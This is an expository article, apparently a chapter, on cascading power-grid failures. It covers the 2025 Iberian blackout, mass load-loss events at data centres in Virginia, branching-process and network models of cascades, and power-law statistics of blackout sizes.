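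By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2,500 MW, including the rise in local demand. That is less than 1 percent of what the continental interconnection was generating on the evening of the 2006 disturbance, and governors across Europe could have replaced it if frequency had been the only problem. But governors do not absorb reactive power, and distant generators cannot absorb much of it because it travels poorly over long distances. The voltage in southern Spain rose steeply, and generators tripped faster than anyone could respond. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reprints part of the panel's report, says that voltage was above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds. The overvoltage brought down the system but did not count as a voltage violation on Europe's incident scale, which requires at least 30 seconds.

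In October 2025 the panel could not explain most of the early trips, partly because several Spanish network and generating companies were slow to supply good data. Its final report concluded that many protection settings broke the requirements or did not suit the grid. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that did not comply. Correct settings would have kept more generators running at first, but the legal limit of 435 kV left even compliant relays little margin, so better settings alone would probably not have prevented the collapse.

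UKERC quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia, which heavy spinning machines provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. Many commentators blamed renewable energy or the shortage of these machines that comes with it. In PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, says that the problem was voltage control, not renewables. He is right about the technology, since wind and solar plants can control voltage if someone requires them to, but the way Spain had connected them did contribute, because the panel identified their fixed power factor as one of the causes.

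### Why load shedding failed and France kept its supply

As frequency fell, automatic relays in Spain and Portugal disconnected pumps and then blocks of customers, much as relays in western Europe did in 2006. Disconnecting load is the right response to low frequency, but it tends to make high voltage worse. The lines carry less current and so consume less reactive power, and the customers' motors and transformers stop absorbing it. More generators then trip on high voltage, supply falls again, and the relays disconnect more customers. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that the defence plans could not have stopped an overvoltage collapse and recommended new plans that also respond to fast changes in voltage.

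The rest of the continent was hardly affected, although it belonged to the same interconnection. Overvoltage weakens with distance for the same reason that help does, so the conditions tripping generators in southern Spain did not extend across France. Relays designed to detect loss of synchronism opened the alternating-current lines between Spain and France about two seconds after the generators began to fall out of step. France lost about 7 MW of load and one nuclear power station, and some places near the border had very brief disruptions.

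No such boundary opened between Spain and Portugal, so the separation left both countries in the same electrical island. No generator in Portugal had tripped before 12:33:18, but voltage there rose along with voltage in southern Spain. India's Eastern grid similarly went dark in 2012 because the split left it connected to a failing neighbour.

The direct-current link to France helped less here than such links had in 2006. Operators had set it to hold its flow constant during the oscillations. It was still in that mode when the other lines to France opened, and it went on exporting power for more than two seconds afterwards, although the peninsula was by then severely short of power. The export probably made little difference so late in the collapse, but a link that holds its flow constant when there is trouble on the other side also does not adjust when one side needs more power.

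### Restoration and the argument over blame

Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the load on their mainland grids. Portugal's operator finished restoring its grid at 00:22 on 29 April, almost twelve hours after the collapse, and Spain's finished at about 04:00, after nearly sixteen hours. Spain began by drawing power from France and Morocco, through connections that had been unable to prevent the collapse. It then added power stations capable of a **black start**, which means starting without power from the grid. Portugal began with two such stations and later received help through Spain. Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, later warned that nobody had ever tested the restoration process in full, according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

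The panel's recommendations address the causes it listed, and none of them needs new technology. Generators, including wind and solar plants, should run in voltage-control mode, and all of Europe should operate its 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV. Owners should check their protection settings, and small solar units should be required to stay connected through brief rises in voltage. The panel also asked for better detection of oscillations and regular black-start tests.

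Its mandate excluded liability, and the dispute over who was responsible has continued. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) maintains that the official reports show that the company did not fail and that no breach by it led to the blackout. The CNMC nevertheless opened a case against it in April 2026 for a "very serious" infringement, with a possible fine of up to 60 million euros, according to Diário de Notícias' *Regulador espanhol culpa Red Eléctrica pelo apagão de 2025*. By May the regulator had opened 66 cases, many of them against the large generating companies. It has said that these cases concern breaches of the rules and do not in themselves attribute the blackout to anyone (González, 2026, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*).

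Much of the argument concerns operating procedure 7.4, Spain's rule on voltage control, which dated from 2000. Cándido, in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*, describes Red Eléctrica's complaint that the CNMC had failed to update the rule in time. The CNMC's president, Cani Fernández, denies that the regulator shelved the update and says that operators had sufficient means of controlling voltage. UKERC draws a lesson about slow governance, though its account of Red Eléctrica's requests relies on the company's own report.

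The panel's findings partly support both sides. The old rules did not require wind and solar plants to respond to voltage, which supports Red Eléctrica's case. But Red Eléctrica had chosen not to replace the missing power station, and more than 40 percent of its reactor capacity was out of service when the first generators tripped. The CNMC is also awkwardly placed to judge the dispute, because it approves the rules it is now enforcing and, like Red Eléctrica, took part in the panel.

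The fines proposed so far are small. *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (Qué!, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the first were for minor infringements, with a ceiling of 600,000 euros. Portugal's industrial association put the losses of Portuguese companies alone at about 2 billion euros. About fifty cases should close in March 2027, and Red Eléctrica's will come last, according to *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (Qué!, 2026).

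### Data centres that leave the grid together

Customers' equipment can also disconnect itself from the grid. When a large customer disconnects, both frequency and voltage rise. Data centres are especially likely to disconnect at the same time because they are large, close together and have backup power that takes over whenever the grid voltage is outside its normal range.

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia, the world's busiest data-centre market. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, described what followed in its *Incident Review* of January 2025. Relays correctly disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared, which is normal practice. The fault was permanent, so each attempt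 caused another short circuit, for a total of six in 82 seconds. None lasted more than 66 milliseconds, but each time the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

Data centres dropped about 1,500 MW of load during this sequence, and utility relays disconnected none of it. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, counts roughly 60 separate data-centre loads of 2 to 85 MW each, at 25 to 30 substations. An operator who had planned for the loss of the largest one would have prepared for less than 6 percent of the load that was lost.

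The data centres' control logic explains most of the loss. Ordinary battery systems take over during a voltage dip and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, usually within moments. But some owners had added a scheme that counts the dips and, after three within a minute, moves the whole site to backup power until someone switches it back by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and some 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours. The reclosing sequence and the counting scheme were both sensible precautions, but apparently nobody had considered how they would interact.

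The data centres reacted in the same way to the same dips, rather than pushing one another off the grid. This makes the event closer to a common-cause failure, such as when many computers run the same faulty software, than to a cascade in the strict sense. The grid also coped easily. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and voltage at 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitors, which produce reactive power.

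A larger event on 22 July 2026 may have included a true cascade. At 07:56 a conductor pulled loose on another 230 kV line in the area, and about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power. Wharton (2026) says in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation by the regional grid operator PJM, that the first loads to switch raised the voltage, and that the high voltage then caused more load to switch. A preliminary timeline from Dominion, the local utility, shows a loss of 2,970 MW followed 67 seconds later by another of 1,099 MW. However, the second loss came ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the faulty line, so a further voltage dip could explain it instead.

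Dominion's area had lost more than a fifth of its load in about a minute. Even so, frequency in the vast eastern interconnection rose only to 60.092 Hz. The voltage rise was a local problem, as it had been in Spain, but here some capacitors disconnected automatically when the voltage rose too far, and operators took the remaining steps to lower it. Customers returned their load to the grid within 30 minutes.

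These events are growing faster than the rules are adapting. PJM puts an earlier one, in February 2025, at about 1,500 MW, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* cites a NERC engineer who put it at 1,800 MW. In June 2025 NERC compared the 2024 loss to a large nuclear power station starting up without warning, and said that existing models did not represent such loads accurately. It has also warned that a sudden, uncoordinated return of the load could be as hard to manage as its loss.

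US federal regulators have told NERC to file its first standards for large computing sites, including those that train and run AI systems, by 31 December 2026. According to Wharton, these will cover connection requirements and the data that planners need for their models. NERC expects to add a requirement in 2027 for how deep or long a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate before it may disconnect. According to a PJM summary, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, says the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Their caution is reasonable for owners, because an unnecessary switch to backup power costs far less than damaged servers, but the grid and its other customers bear most of the risk.

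## Mathematical models of cascading failure

Rerouted power spread the failures in Germany and India, and rising voltage spread them in Spain. The simplest mathematical model of a cascade leaves out such differences and keeps one number, the **propagation rate** (λ), which is the average number of further failures each failure causes. More physically detailed models add the load on each component, then the layout of the network, then the laws that determine how power flows.

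### Branching processes

A branching process models a cascade as a family tree. One line fails and causes a random number of further failures, called its children. Each child independently causes more failures in the same way, and the cascade ends when a generation has no children.

If each failure has a small chance of causing each of many others, the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly m children is e^(−λ) λ^m / m!. The total number of failures S, counting the first, then has this distribution:

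P(S = s) = e^(−λs) (λs)^(s−1) / s!

For s = 1 the formula gives e^(−λ), the chance that the first failure has no children. For s = 2 it gives λe^(−2λ), the chance that the first failure has one child and that child has none.

The average size of a cascade is the sum of the average number of failures in each generation. The first generation has one failure, the second has λ on average, the third λ², and so on. When λ is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − λ), so the average cascade has two failures at λ = 0.5 and ten at λ = 0.9.

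At λ = 1 the sum grows without limit. Every cascade still ends, but large ones are common enough to make the average size infinite. When s is large, the chance of more than s failures is about 0.8s^(−1/2), so a cascade a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer. This relation is a power law, and the value of λ at which it appears is the critical point. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, note that the exponent is the same for almost any distribution of children. Above λ = 1, some cascades would never end in an unlimited network.

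A real grid has a finite number of lines, so Dobson and colleagues count any cascade that would exceed that number as a failure of every line. The table applies this convention to a grid of 1,000 lines, starting from one failure.

| λ | Average size, unlimited grid | Average size, 1,000 lines | Chance of more than 100 failures | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.001% |
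| 0.99 | 100 | 41 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | infinite | 50 | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.1 | infinite | 185 | 19% | 18% |

Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cascade about four times larger, but total failure more than a thousand times as likely. Below the critical point, the power law holds only up to a certain size, beyond which the probabilities fall much faster. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) gives that size as roughly 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ), which is about 190 failures at λ = 0.9 and about 20,000 at λ = 0.99. A cascade in a grid of 1,000 lines can't reach 20,000 failures, so at λ = 0.99 the grid behaves almost as if it were at the critical point.

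Small cascades give little warning of total failure. The first failure causes no others 41 percent of the time at λ = 0.9 and 33 percent of the time at λ = 1.1. An operator would need a long record to tell the two grids apart, although total failure is about 18,000 times as likely at λ = 1.1. The convention of counting every oversized cascade as total failure can overstate the risk when λ is only slightly above 1, because a real cascade could slow down as it ran short of lines to disconnect.

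### Estimates of λ from outage records

*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) estimated λ from 14 years of records kept by a large North American utility. The records give the starting time, to the nearest minute, of 10,942 automatic outages on a network of 614 lines. An outage counted as the start of a new cascade if it came an hour or more after the previous outage, and as the start of a new generation within the same cascade if it came more than a minute but less than an hour after. This gave 6,687 cascades, 84 percent of which ended with the first generation. Dividing the number of children by the number of parents gave a λ of 0.28.

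That average is far below the critical point, but λ was 0.55 in cascades with at least one weather-related outage and 0.13 in the others. Part of this difference may be due to common-cause failure, since a storm can bring down several lines that have no effect on one another, and the method counts any outage that follows within the hour as a child. Such coincidences account for only 4 to 6 percent of outages over the whole record, but they are more frequent in storms, so 0.55 probably overstates how strongly one failure causes another in bad weather.

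In the record, two initial outages coincided in 8.4 percent of cascades. If lines failed independently, this would happen in at most 0.2 percent. More than half of the pairs were lines that met at the same substation, where one fault can lead breakers to disconnect both. The N-1 criterion does not cover such double losses.

A constant λ of 0.28 underestimates how often large cascades occur. Starting from a single failure, it gives about a 0.04 percent chance of ten or more outages, but 0.7 percent of the recorded cascades were that large. Multiple initial outages explain some of the gap. Cascades also become more likely to continue as they go on. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) counts generations instead of lines in the same data, and finds that the probability of a cascade having exactly k generations is proportional to about k^(−3). On that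 fitted curve, a cascade has a 17 percent chance of continuing after its first generation, 38 percent after its second and 67 percent after its fifth.

In storms, the exponent dropped from about 3 to 2.2, which makes long cascades more common. Dobson calculates that 3.7 percent of cascades in storms reach ten generations, compared with 0.5 percent of all cascades. A single λ therefore summarizes ordinary days usefully but is a poor guide to the rare days when large blackouts happen.

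### CASCADE and the effect of load

A branching process takes λ as an input, whereas the CASCADE model derives it from how heavily loaded the system is. *A loading-dependent model of probabilistic cascading failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2005) describes the model in full. It has n identical components, each with a random load drawn uniformly between a minimum and a maximum. A component fails if its load exceeds a fixed limit. A disturbance starts the cascade by adding a small load D to every component. Each component that fails then adds a fixed load P to each of the others, which may push more of them over the limit. The calculation repeats until a round produces no new failures, and the result is the number of failed components.

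Dobson and his co-authors give an example with 1,000 components, a limit of 1, and both D and P equal to 0.0004. The highest initial load is always 1, so raising the average load narrows the range of initial loads. At an average load of 0.6, the loads run from 0.2 to 1, with one component for every 0.0008 of load on average. An extra 0.0004 therefore pushes about half a component over the limit, so λ is about 0.5. The spacing between loads halves at an average load of 0.8, which raises λ to 1, and halves again at 0.9, which raises λ to 2.

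The outcomes change sharply over that range. At a load of 0.6, large cascades are extremely rare. At 0.8, the critical point, cascade sizes follow an approximate power law. At 0.9, which is only one eighth more load, there is an 80 percent chance that all 1,000 components fail. Intermediate outcomes, such as 700 failures, become impossible because that many failures add enough load to push every surviving component over its limit. A planner could prevent this by keeping λ below some limit less than 1, as the 2004 paper on branching processes proposes, but the grid would then carry less power on most days.

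In the model, λ = np, where n is the number of components and p is the chance that one failure causes the failure of one particular other component. A system of a thousand components is therefore at the critical point, λ = 1, when p is one in a thousand. Dobson and colleagues infer that many rare interactions can be as dangerous as a few likely ones. They speculate that controlling a grid over an internet could add such interactions, and observe that traditional grid controls are designed to separate interactions by distance, frequency and time scale.

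If p stays the same, λ rises with n, and a larger grid is more dangerous. But in a larger grid, the power from a failed line may spread over more lines and affect each of them less, which lowers p. CASCADE can't determine whether larger grids are more dangerous, because its user chooses P.

Later work has tested how much the power law depends on these simplifications. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart, 2018) shows that at the critical point the chance of at least k failures among N lines is proportional to k^(−1/2) √(1 − k/N). The second factor is close to 1 for small cascades and falls to zero as k approaches N. In a grid of 1,000 lines, it cuts the chance of 900 or more failures to about a third of the plain power law's value. The cruder branching calculation gives a 2.5 percent chance of total failure at the critical point, whereas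 CASCADE gives 0.3 percent.

Sloothaak and colleagues also replace the fixed load P with a more realistic rule, in which the surviving lines share the whole load equally. Each failure adds more load to each surviving line than the previous failure did. Under this rule, their proof of the power law generally covers only cascades much smaller than the square root of the number of lines, which is about 32 in a grid of 1,000 lines. The limit is higher if spare capacity is spread evenly, as it is in CASCADE.

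### The Motter-Lai model

In CASCADE, every component affects every other equally, so the model leaves out how the components are connected. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) includes the connections, using a model of points joined by links that is general enough to represent the internet as well as a power grid. One unit of traffic travels between every pair of points along the shortest path, and the load on a point is the number of these paths that pass through it. Each point can carry its initial load multiplied by (1 + α), where α is the tolerance. With α = 0.2, for example, every point can carry 20 percent more than its initial load.

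The cascade begins when one point is removed. Traffic that passed through it takes new shortest paths, which may overload other points. The overloaded points fail and the paths change again, until every remaining point is within its capacity. The model's output is the share of the network still connected in one piece.

Motter and Lai found that the damage from a failure depended on how unevenly load was spread across the network. If a few points carried much more load than the rest, removing one of them could break up a large part of the network, while removing a random point usually did little. If loads were similar, the network was much more robust. Their model therefore gives a reason to protect particular points, which neither a branching process nor CASCADE can identify.

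However, electricity does not follow shortest paths. A shortest-path rule would put all 800 MW in the earlier example on one of the two parallel lines.

### OPA and the slow drift towards the critical point

The OPA model calculates power flows from electrical laws. Its name stands for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska, whose researchers developed it. It uses what engineers call the DC approximation, which has nothing to do with direct-current links. The approximation ignores losses and treats voltage as equal everywhere, so that the flow on the line between points i and j is

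f = (δᵢ − δⱼ) / x

Here δ is the phase angle at each end of the line, meaning how far the alternating current there is ahead or behind in its cycle. The line's reactance, x, is the main part of its impedance. The flows into and out of each point must balance, which gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly.

A simulated blackout starts with random line outages. The program then adjusts generator output to meet demand within the limits of the remaining equipment, and sheds load only where it must. Any line overloaded in the process fails with a set probability. The program repeats these steps until no more lines fail, and the total load shed is the size of the blackout. *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model* (Carreras, Dobson and colleagues, 2002) found that blackout sizes could follow a power law when demand was close to certain critical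 levels.

That result does not explain why a real grid would operate near such a level. *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2004) proposes an answer, using a version of OPA that includes changes over years, such as growing demand, new generating capacity and engineers' responses to failures. When the grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare and it is cheaper to use the existing lines more heavily than to build new ones. As the margin shrinks, blackouts become more frequent and utilities strengthen the grid. The two pressures balance near the critical point without anyone aiming for it. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, and their standard example is a pile of sand that grows steeper until avalanches carry away as much sand as falls on it.

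If this is right, efforts to prevent blackouts can have unwanted effects. Dobson and colleagues report in their 2007 overview that an upgrade that at first made simulated blackouts less frequent could eventually make large ones more frequent. In the model, engineers strengthen the grid in response to blackouts. If a measure prevents small blackouts without adding capacity, demand keeps growing while upgrades become rarer, so the next serious disturbance hits a grid with less spare capacity. Newman, Carreras and colleagues used a simulation of this kind in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* to study how slow changes in demand and capacity affect attempts to reduce blackout risk.

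The result applies to measures that hide a shortage of capacity, not to load shedding, which accepts a small blackout to prevent a large one. It also depends on the assumption that blackouts drive investment. The long lists of recommendations after the 2003 North American and 2025 Iberian blackouts suggest that they do to some extent, but planners also build lines to meet expected demand, which would weaken the effect.

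The evidence that real grids organise themselves in this way is mixed. Simulated blackout sizes in OPA follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.6, within the range of −1.3 to −2.0 found in blackout records. But CASCADE and a branching process at λ = 1 give exponents of −1.4 and −1.5 without any slow changes, and a rival explanation attributes the power law to the sizes of cities. A matching exponent is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

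Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, find it unclear how the self-organisation would work. They cite a simulation by Ren and colleagues in which repeated upgrades led instead to an exponential distribution, where very large blackouts are much rarer. Kornbluth and colleagues think it more likely that utilities compromise between safety and cost in a way that leaves λ slightly below 1.

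The measured λ of 0.28 is a problem for both explanations, because a grid near the critical point should have a λ close to 1. They may be compatible if λ is low on most days and approaches 1 only when the grid is under stress. The exponent of 2.2 in storms gives this some support, because in a branching process at λ = 1 the probability of exactly k generations is proportional to k^(−2) for large k. But unrelated outages also look like a cascade most often during storms, so the match could be misleading.

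### Why failures do not spread only to neighbours

In a power grid, a tripped line can affect others far away, as when power rerouted through India's Eastern grid in 2012. Dobson and colleagues add that oscillations can affect the whole network. Many network models instead treat a cascade like an infection that passes from each failed point to its immediate neighbours.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010), Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack simulated failures and attacks in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test network. For each failure or attack, they compared the blackout size from a model of power flow with two measures that use only the network's layout: the average path length and the loss of connections between generators and customers. The three measures showed some similar trends but were only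 mildly correlated for individual failures. The researchers concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability by layout alone can be misleading.

Kornbluth and colleagues seem to disagree. They ran similar experiments with a power-flow model and with Motter and Lai's shortest-path model, and got similar distributions of blackout sizes. They think the physical law of flow matters less than the layout of the network, the spare capacity of its lines and the order in which overloaded lines fail.

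In one set of power-flow simulations, each line's limit was set according to the N-1 criterion and two lines were then removed at random. The criterion made cascades rare, with no further failures in about 97 percent of runs, but it did not eliminate the largest ones. In the model of the western US grid, the size of a cascade depended heavily on the order of failures. The largest blackouts typically took out about 40 percent of lines if all overloaded lines failed at once, but about 6 percent if only the most overloaded line failed at each step. The second case is closer to how lines overheat, because an overloaded line takes time to sag, and another line's failure may relieve it first. In both cases, blackouts were nearly always either very small or very large.

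The two studies are compatible because Kornbluth's group compared how often blackouts of each size occur, while Hines's group compared the damage from particular failures. A model can get the frequencies about right and still identify the wrong lines as dangerous. The objection also applies less to the Motter-Lai model than to a model of infection between neighbours, because traffic in the Motter-Lai model can reroute across the whole network. An engineer deciding which line to reinforce needs a power-flow model, but a simpler one may be enough to estimate how often large blackouts will occur in a region.

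Outage records support the view that distance from a failure is a poor guide to danger. Dobson and colleagues found that further outages followed 25 percent of the time when a cascade began with outages in separate parts of the network, compared with 16 percent when the initial outages were connected. Of the ten lines that most often started cascades, only six were also among the ten that most often spread them.

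Hines, Dobson and Rezaei later simulated many cascades for *Cascading power outages propagate locally in an influence graph that is not the actual grid topology* (2017), and recorded how often the failure of one line led to the failure of another in the next generation. They used these records to build an influence graph, in which two lines are neighbours if one tends to bring down the other, even if they are far apart on the ground. Cascades generated from this graph had almost the same distribution of sizes as the original simulations. The graph can also be used to identify which lines to strengthen to limit the spread.

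### What detailed simulations and machine learning add

A power-flow simulation shows which lines fail and how many megawatts of load are lost, but only for the mechanisms its designers include. Basic OPA covers overloaded lines. It holds voltage constant, so it could not have reproduced the Spanish cascade of 2025, and it ignores the timing of events, so it leaves out the loss of synchronism that split the European and Indian grids. Other models add some of the missing mechanisms. *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances* (Chen, Thorp and Dobson) adds hidden failures, which are faults in protective relays that go unnoticed until a nearby disturbance causes the relays to disconnect equipment wrongly. A later version of OPA, AC OPA, uses the full alternating-current equations, including voltage.

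More detailed models take more computing time, and there are very many cases to simulate. A grid of 1,000 lines has 499,500 possible pairs of initial failures and about 166 million possible sets of three. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) defends simple probabilistic models on these grounds, arguing that an approximate model of cascading is better than none.

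Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) combined the two approaches in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*. They ran AC OPA on a test grid with 118 connection points and fitted a branching process to the results. This let them estimate the distribution of blackout sizes from far fewer simulated cascades than counting outcomes directly would have required.

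Qi and colleagues use a branching process that tracks three kinds of outage together, which are tripped lines, lost load and isolated connection points. They replace λ with a table of rates, with one entry for each way in which one kind can cause another. The table's largest eigenvalue determines whether cascades die out. Suppose there are two kinds of outage, and each failure causes on average 0.5 more of its own kind and 0.3 of the other. Counting only one kind and its direct effects on itself would give a λ of 0.5 and an average cascade of two failures. The combined system has an eigenvalue of 0.8 and an average cascade of five failures. Qi and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations, where the system was closer to the critical point when they included the links between kinds of outage.

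Researchers can also save time by training a neural network to predict the results of a physical simulation from the state of the grid and the first failures. They run the simulation many times to generate the training data. Once trained, the network can assess a new case much faster than the simulation, which could let operators check more combinations of failures as conditions change. Many of these predictors are graph neural networks, whose structure follows the layout of the grid. Varbella, Amara and colleagues published *PowerGraph* (2024), a public collection of simulated power flows and cascades for training and comparing these networks.

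Non-local spread makes the task harder for these predictors too. A standard graph neural network passes information only between neighbouring points at each step, so it needs many steps, or extra connections, to represent an effect on the far side of the grid. Its accuracy also depends on the simulation that produced its training data. If that simulation holds voltage constant, the data contain no cascade like the one in Spain, so the neural network can't learn to predict one from them.

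## How large blackouts get, and whether larger interconnections make them worse

Models of cascading failure predict how often blackouts of each size occur, and researchers can test those predictions against records of past blackouts. The records also help show whether larger interconnections have worse blackouts, but the largest blackouts are so rare that decades of data contain only a few.

### What the records show

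The most studied records are the reports that North American utilities sent to NERC. A utility had to report a blackout if, for example, it lost 300 MW of load for more than 15 minutes in an uncontrolled event, or if 50,000 customers lost supply for an hour. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of these reports, from 1984 to 2006. They raised the figures for four of the largest western blackouts because utilities had filed the original reports in a hurry and later accounts gave higher losses.

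They fitted a power law to the largest blackouts, in which the chance that a blackout exceeds size x is proportional to x^(−α). The exponent α measures how quickly blackouts become rarer as they get larger. Blackouts larger than 10x are ten times rarer than those larger than x if α is 1, about six times rarer if α is 0.8, and about twenty times rarer if α is 1.3. Many papers instead give the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1. The range of 1.3 to 2.0 mentioned earlier for blackout records is a range of density exponents, so it corresponds to an α of 0.3 to 1.0.

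Later studies used other records. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) used reports that utilities sent to the US Department of Energy between 2002 and 2018. In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) studied events at five US local distribution utilities and measured each by its cost to customers, which they assumed to be proportional to the hours without power.

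| Records | Years | Measure of size | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western interconnection | 1984–2006 | load lost | 0.98 ± 0.10 |
| Western interconnection | 1984–2006 | customers | 0.92 ± 0.11 |
| Eastern interconnection | 1984–2006 | load lost | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
| Eastern interconnection | 1984–2006 | customers | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| All of North America | 1984–2006 | load lost | 1.16 ± 0.10 |
| All of North America | 1984–2006 | customers | 0.82 ± 0.05 |
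| US reports to the Department of Energy | 2002–2018 | customers | 1.31 ± 0.08 |
| Five local US utilities | 6 to 17 years each | cost to customers | from 0.73 (0.65–0.82) to 1.47 (1.3–1.6) |

Most of these estimates are near 1, but the two for customers across the continent, 0.82 and 1.31, differ by far more than their stated errors. This may be partly because the analysts started the tail at different sizes. Carreras and colleagues started at 90,000 customers. They cite two other analyses of North American records that started at 230,000 and 291,000 customers and found exponents of 1.3 and 1.14. Their own exponents for load are also higher where the fit starts higher, at 850 MW for the continent compared with about 250 MW for the two regions. The curve may therefore steepen towards the largest blackouts, in which case no single exponent describes the whole tail. However, a higher starting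 point also leaves fewer blackouts to fit, and the fit for load lost in the eastern interconnection was poor even with 204 blackouts.

Records from other countries also have heavy tails. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists published exponents that correspond to an α of about 0.6 for New Zealand and Sweden, 0.7 for Norway and 0.8 for China. These studies did not all measure size in the same way, so the differences between countries mean little.

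A heavy tail does not prove that failures cascaded. The largest events at the five utilities Ahmad and Dobson studied were storms that caused hundreds of separate outages, and *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system* (2026) finds an approximate power law in the number of outages per large event on another local network. Hurricanes and other major events accounted for 80 percent of the hours that US customers spent without power in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). An exponent fitted to all reported blackouts therefore depends on the weather as well as the grid.

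### Why it matters whether the exponent is above 1

Suppose an analyst sorts blackouts into bands of 100 to 1,000 MW, 1,000 to 10,000 MW and so on. If α is 1, each band contributes the same amount to the total load lost, because its blackouts are ten times larger and ten times rarer than those in the band below. If α is 1.3, each band contributes half as much as the one below it, so the average blackout size is finite. If α is 0.8, each band contributes about 1.6 times as much as the one below it, and the average grows without limit as the analyst includes larger bands.

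No blackout can be larger than the whole interconnection, so when α is 1 or less, the average blackout size depends heavily on the size of the interconnection. Suppose the tail starts at 250 MW and keeps the same exponent up to a maximum size. If that maximum rises from 25,000 to 250,000 MW, the average grows from about 1,500 to 2,800 MW when α is 0.82, but only from about 810 to 930 MW when α is 1.31.

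This is a statistical reason to think larger interconnections have worse blackouts, but it holds only if the power law continues up to the largest possible blackout. North American records can't confirm that it does, because no blackout there has taken down all or nearly all of a large interconnection. The argument also doesn't account for any change in how often blackouts happen when two grids join.

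Average blackout size is also hard to measure when α is close to 1. The western interconnection had 111 blackouts of at least 100 MW in 22 years, or about five a year. Carreras and colleagues estimated their average size at 1,500 MW, with a standard deviation of 4,500 MW. They then drew random samples from the fitted distribution to test how accurate averages from shorter records would be. A one-year average came within 500 MW of the true average only 15 percent of the time, and a ten-year average did so slightly more than half the time. If an operator reports that its average blackout has shrunk over the past decade, the decline may be due to chance.

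Ahmad and Dobson propose averaging the logarithms of the costs instead, which gives a stable figure for any exponent. For four of their five utilities, estimating the ordinary average as precisely would take at least a hundred times as many events. They also extend the fitted line beyond the largest event on record, up to a total blackout lasting a month. They admit the extension is uncertain but find it more reasonable than assuming the worst blackout has already happened. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) likewise uses the trend for the largest blackouts customers may experience.

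Large blackouts account for most of the expected damage even though they are rare. About a quarter of the western blackouts above 100 MW were also above 1,000 MW. If the cost of a blackout is proportional to the load lost, these larger blackouts contributed two to three times as much to the expected cost as all the others. If larger blackouts also last longer, so that cost grows with the 1.5th power of the load lost, they contributed about twelve times as much. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the whole interconnection, at 150,000 MW, raises that ratio from twelve to fifty-five. The finding that large blackouts matter more is fairly secure, but the ratio depends on whether the calculation includes an event that nobody has observed.

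Some researchers hope to use the exponent as a warning. In *Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality*, Salvaña and Tangonan (2025) tracked it in Texas from 2014 to 2022 and found that it fell below 1 in mid-2020, months before the state's power crisis of February 2021. They treat 1 as the threshold at which the average becomes infinite. But they fitted the probability density, for which the threshold is 2, and all their values, from about 0.6 to 1.6, were below that. The exponent had also fallen below 1 in earlier periods, and no comparable crisis followed.

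### A critical point or the sizes of cities

According to the theory in the previous section, growing demand and repeated upgrades keep a grid near a critical point, where a branching process produces a power law. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) found two signs of this in 15 years of North American blackouts. Blackout sizes had a power-law tail, and blackouts at one time were moderately correlated with blackouts much later. The theory predicts some correlation over time because a large blackout leads to upgrades that affect the grid for years. A sandpile model gave results of the same form.

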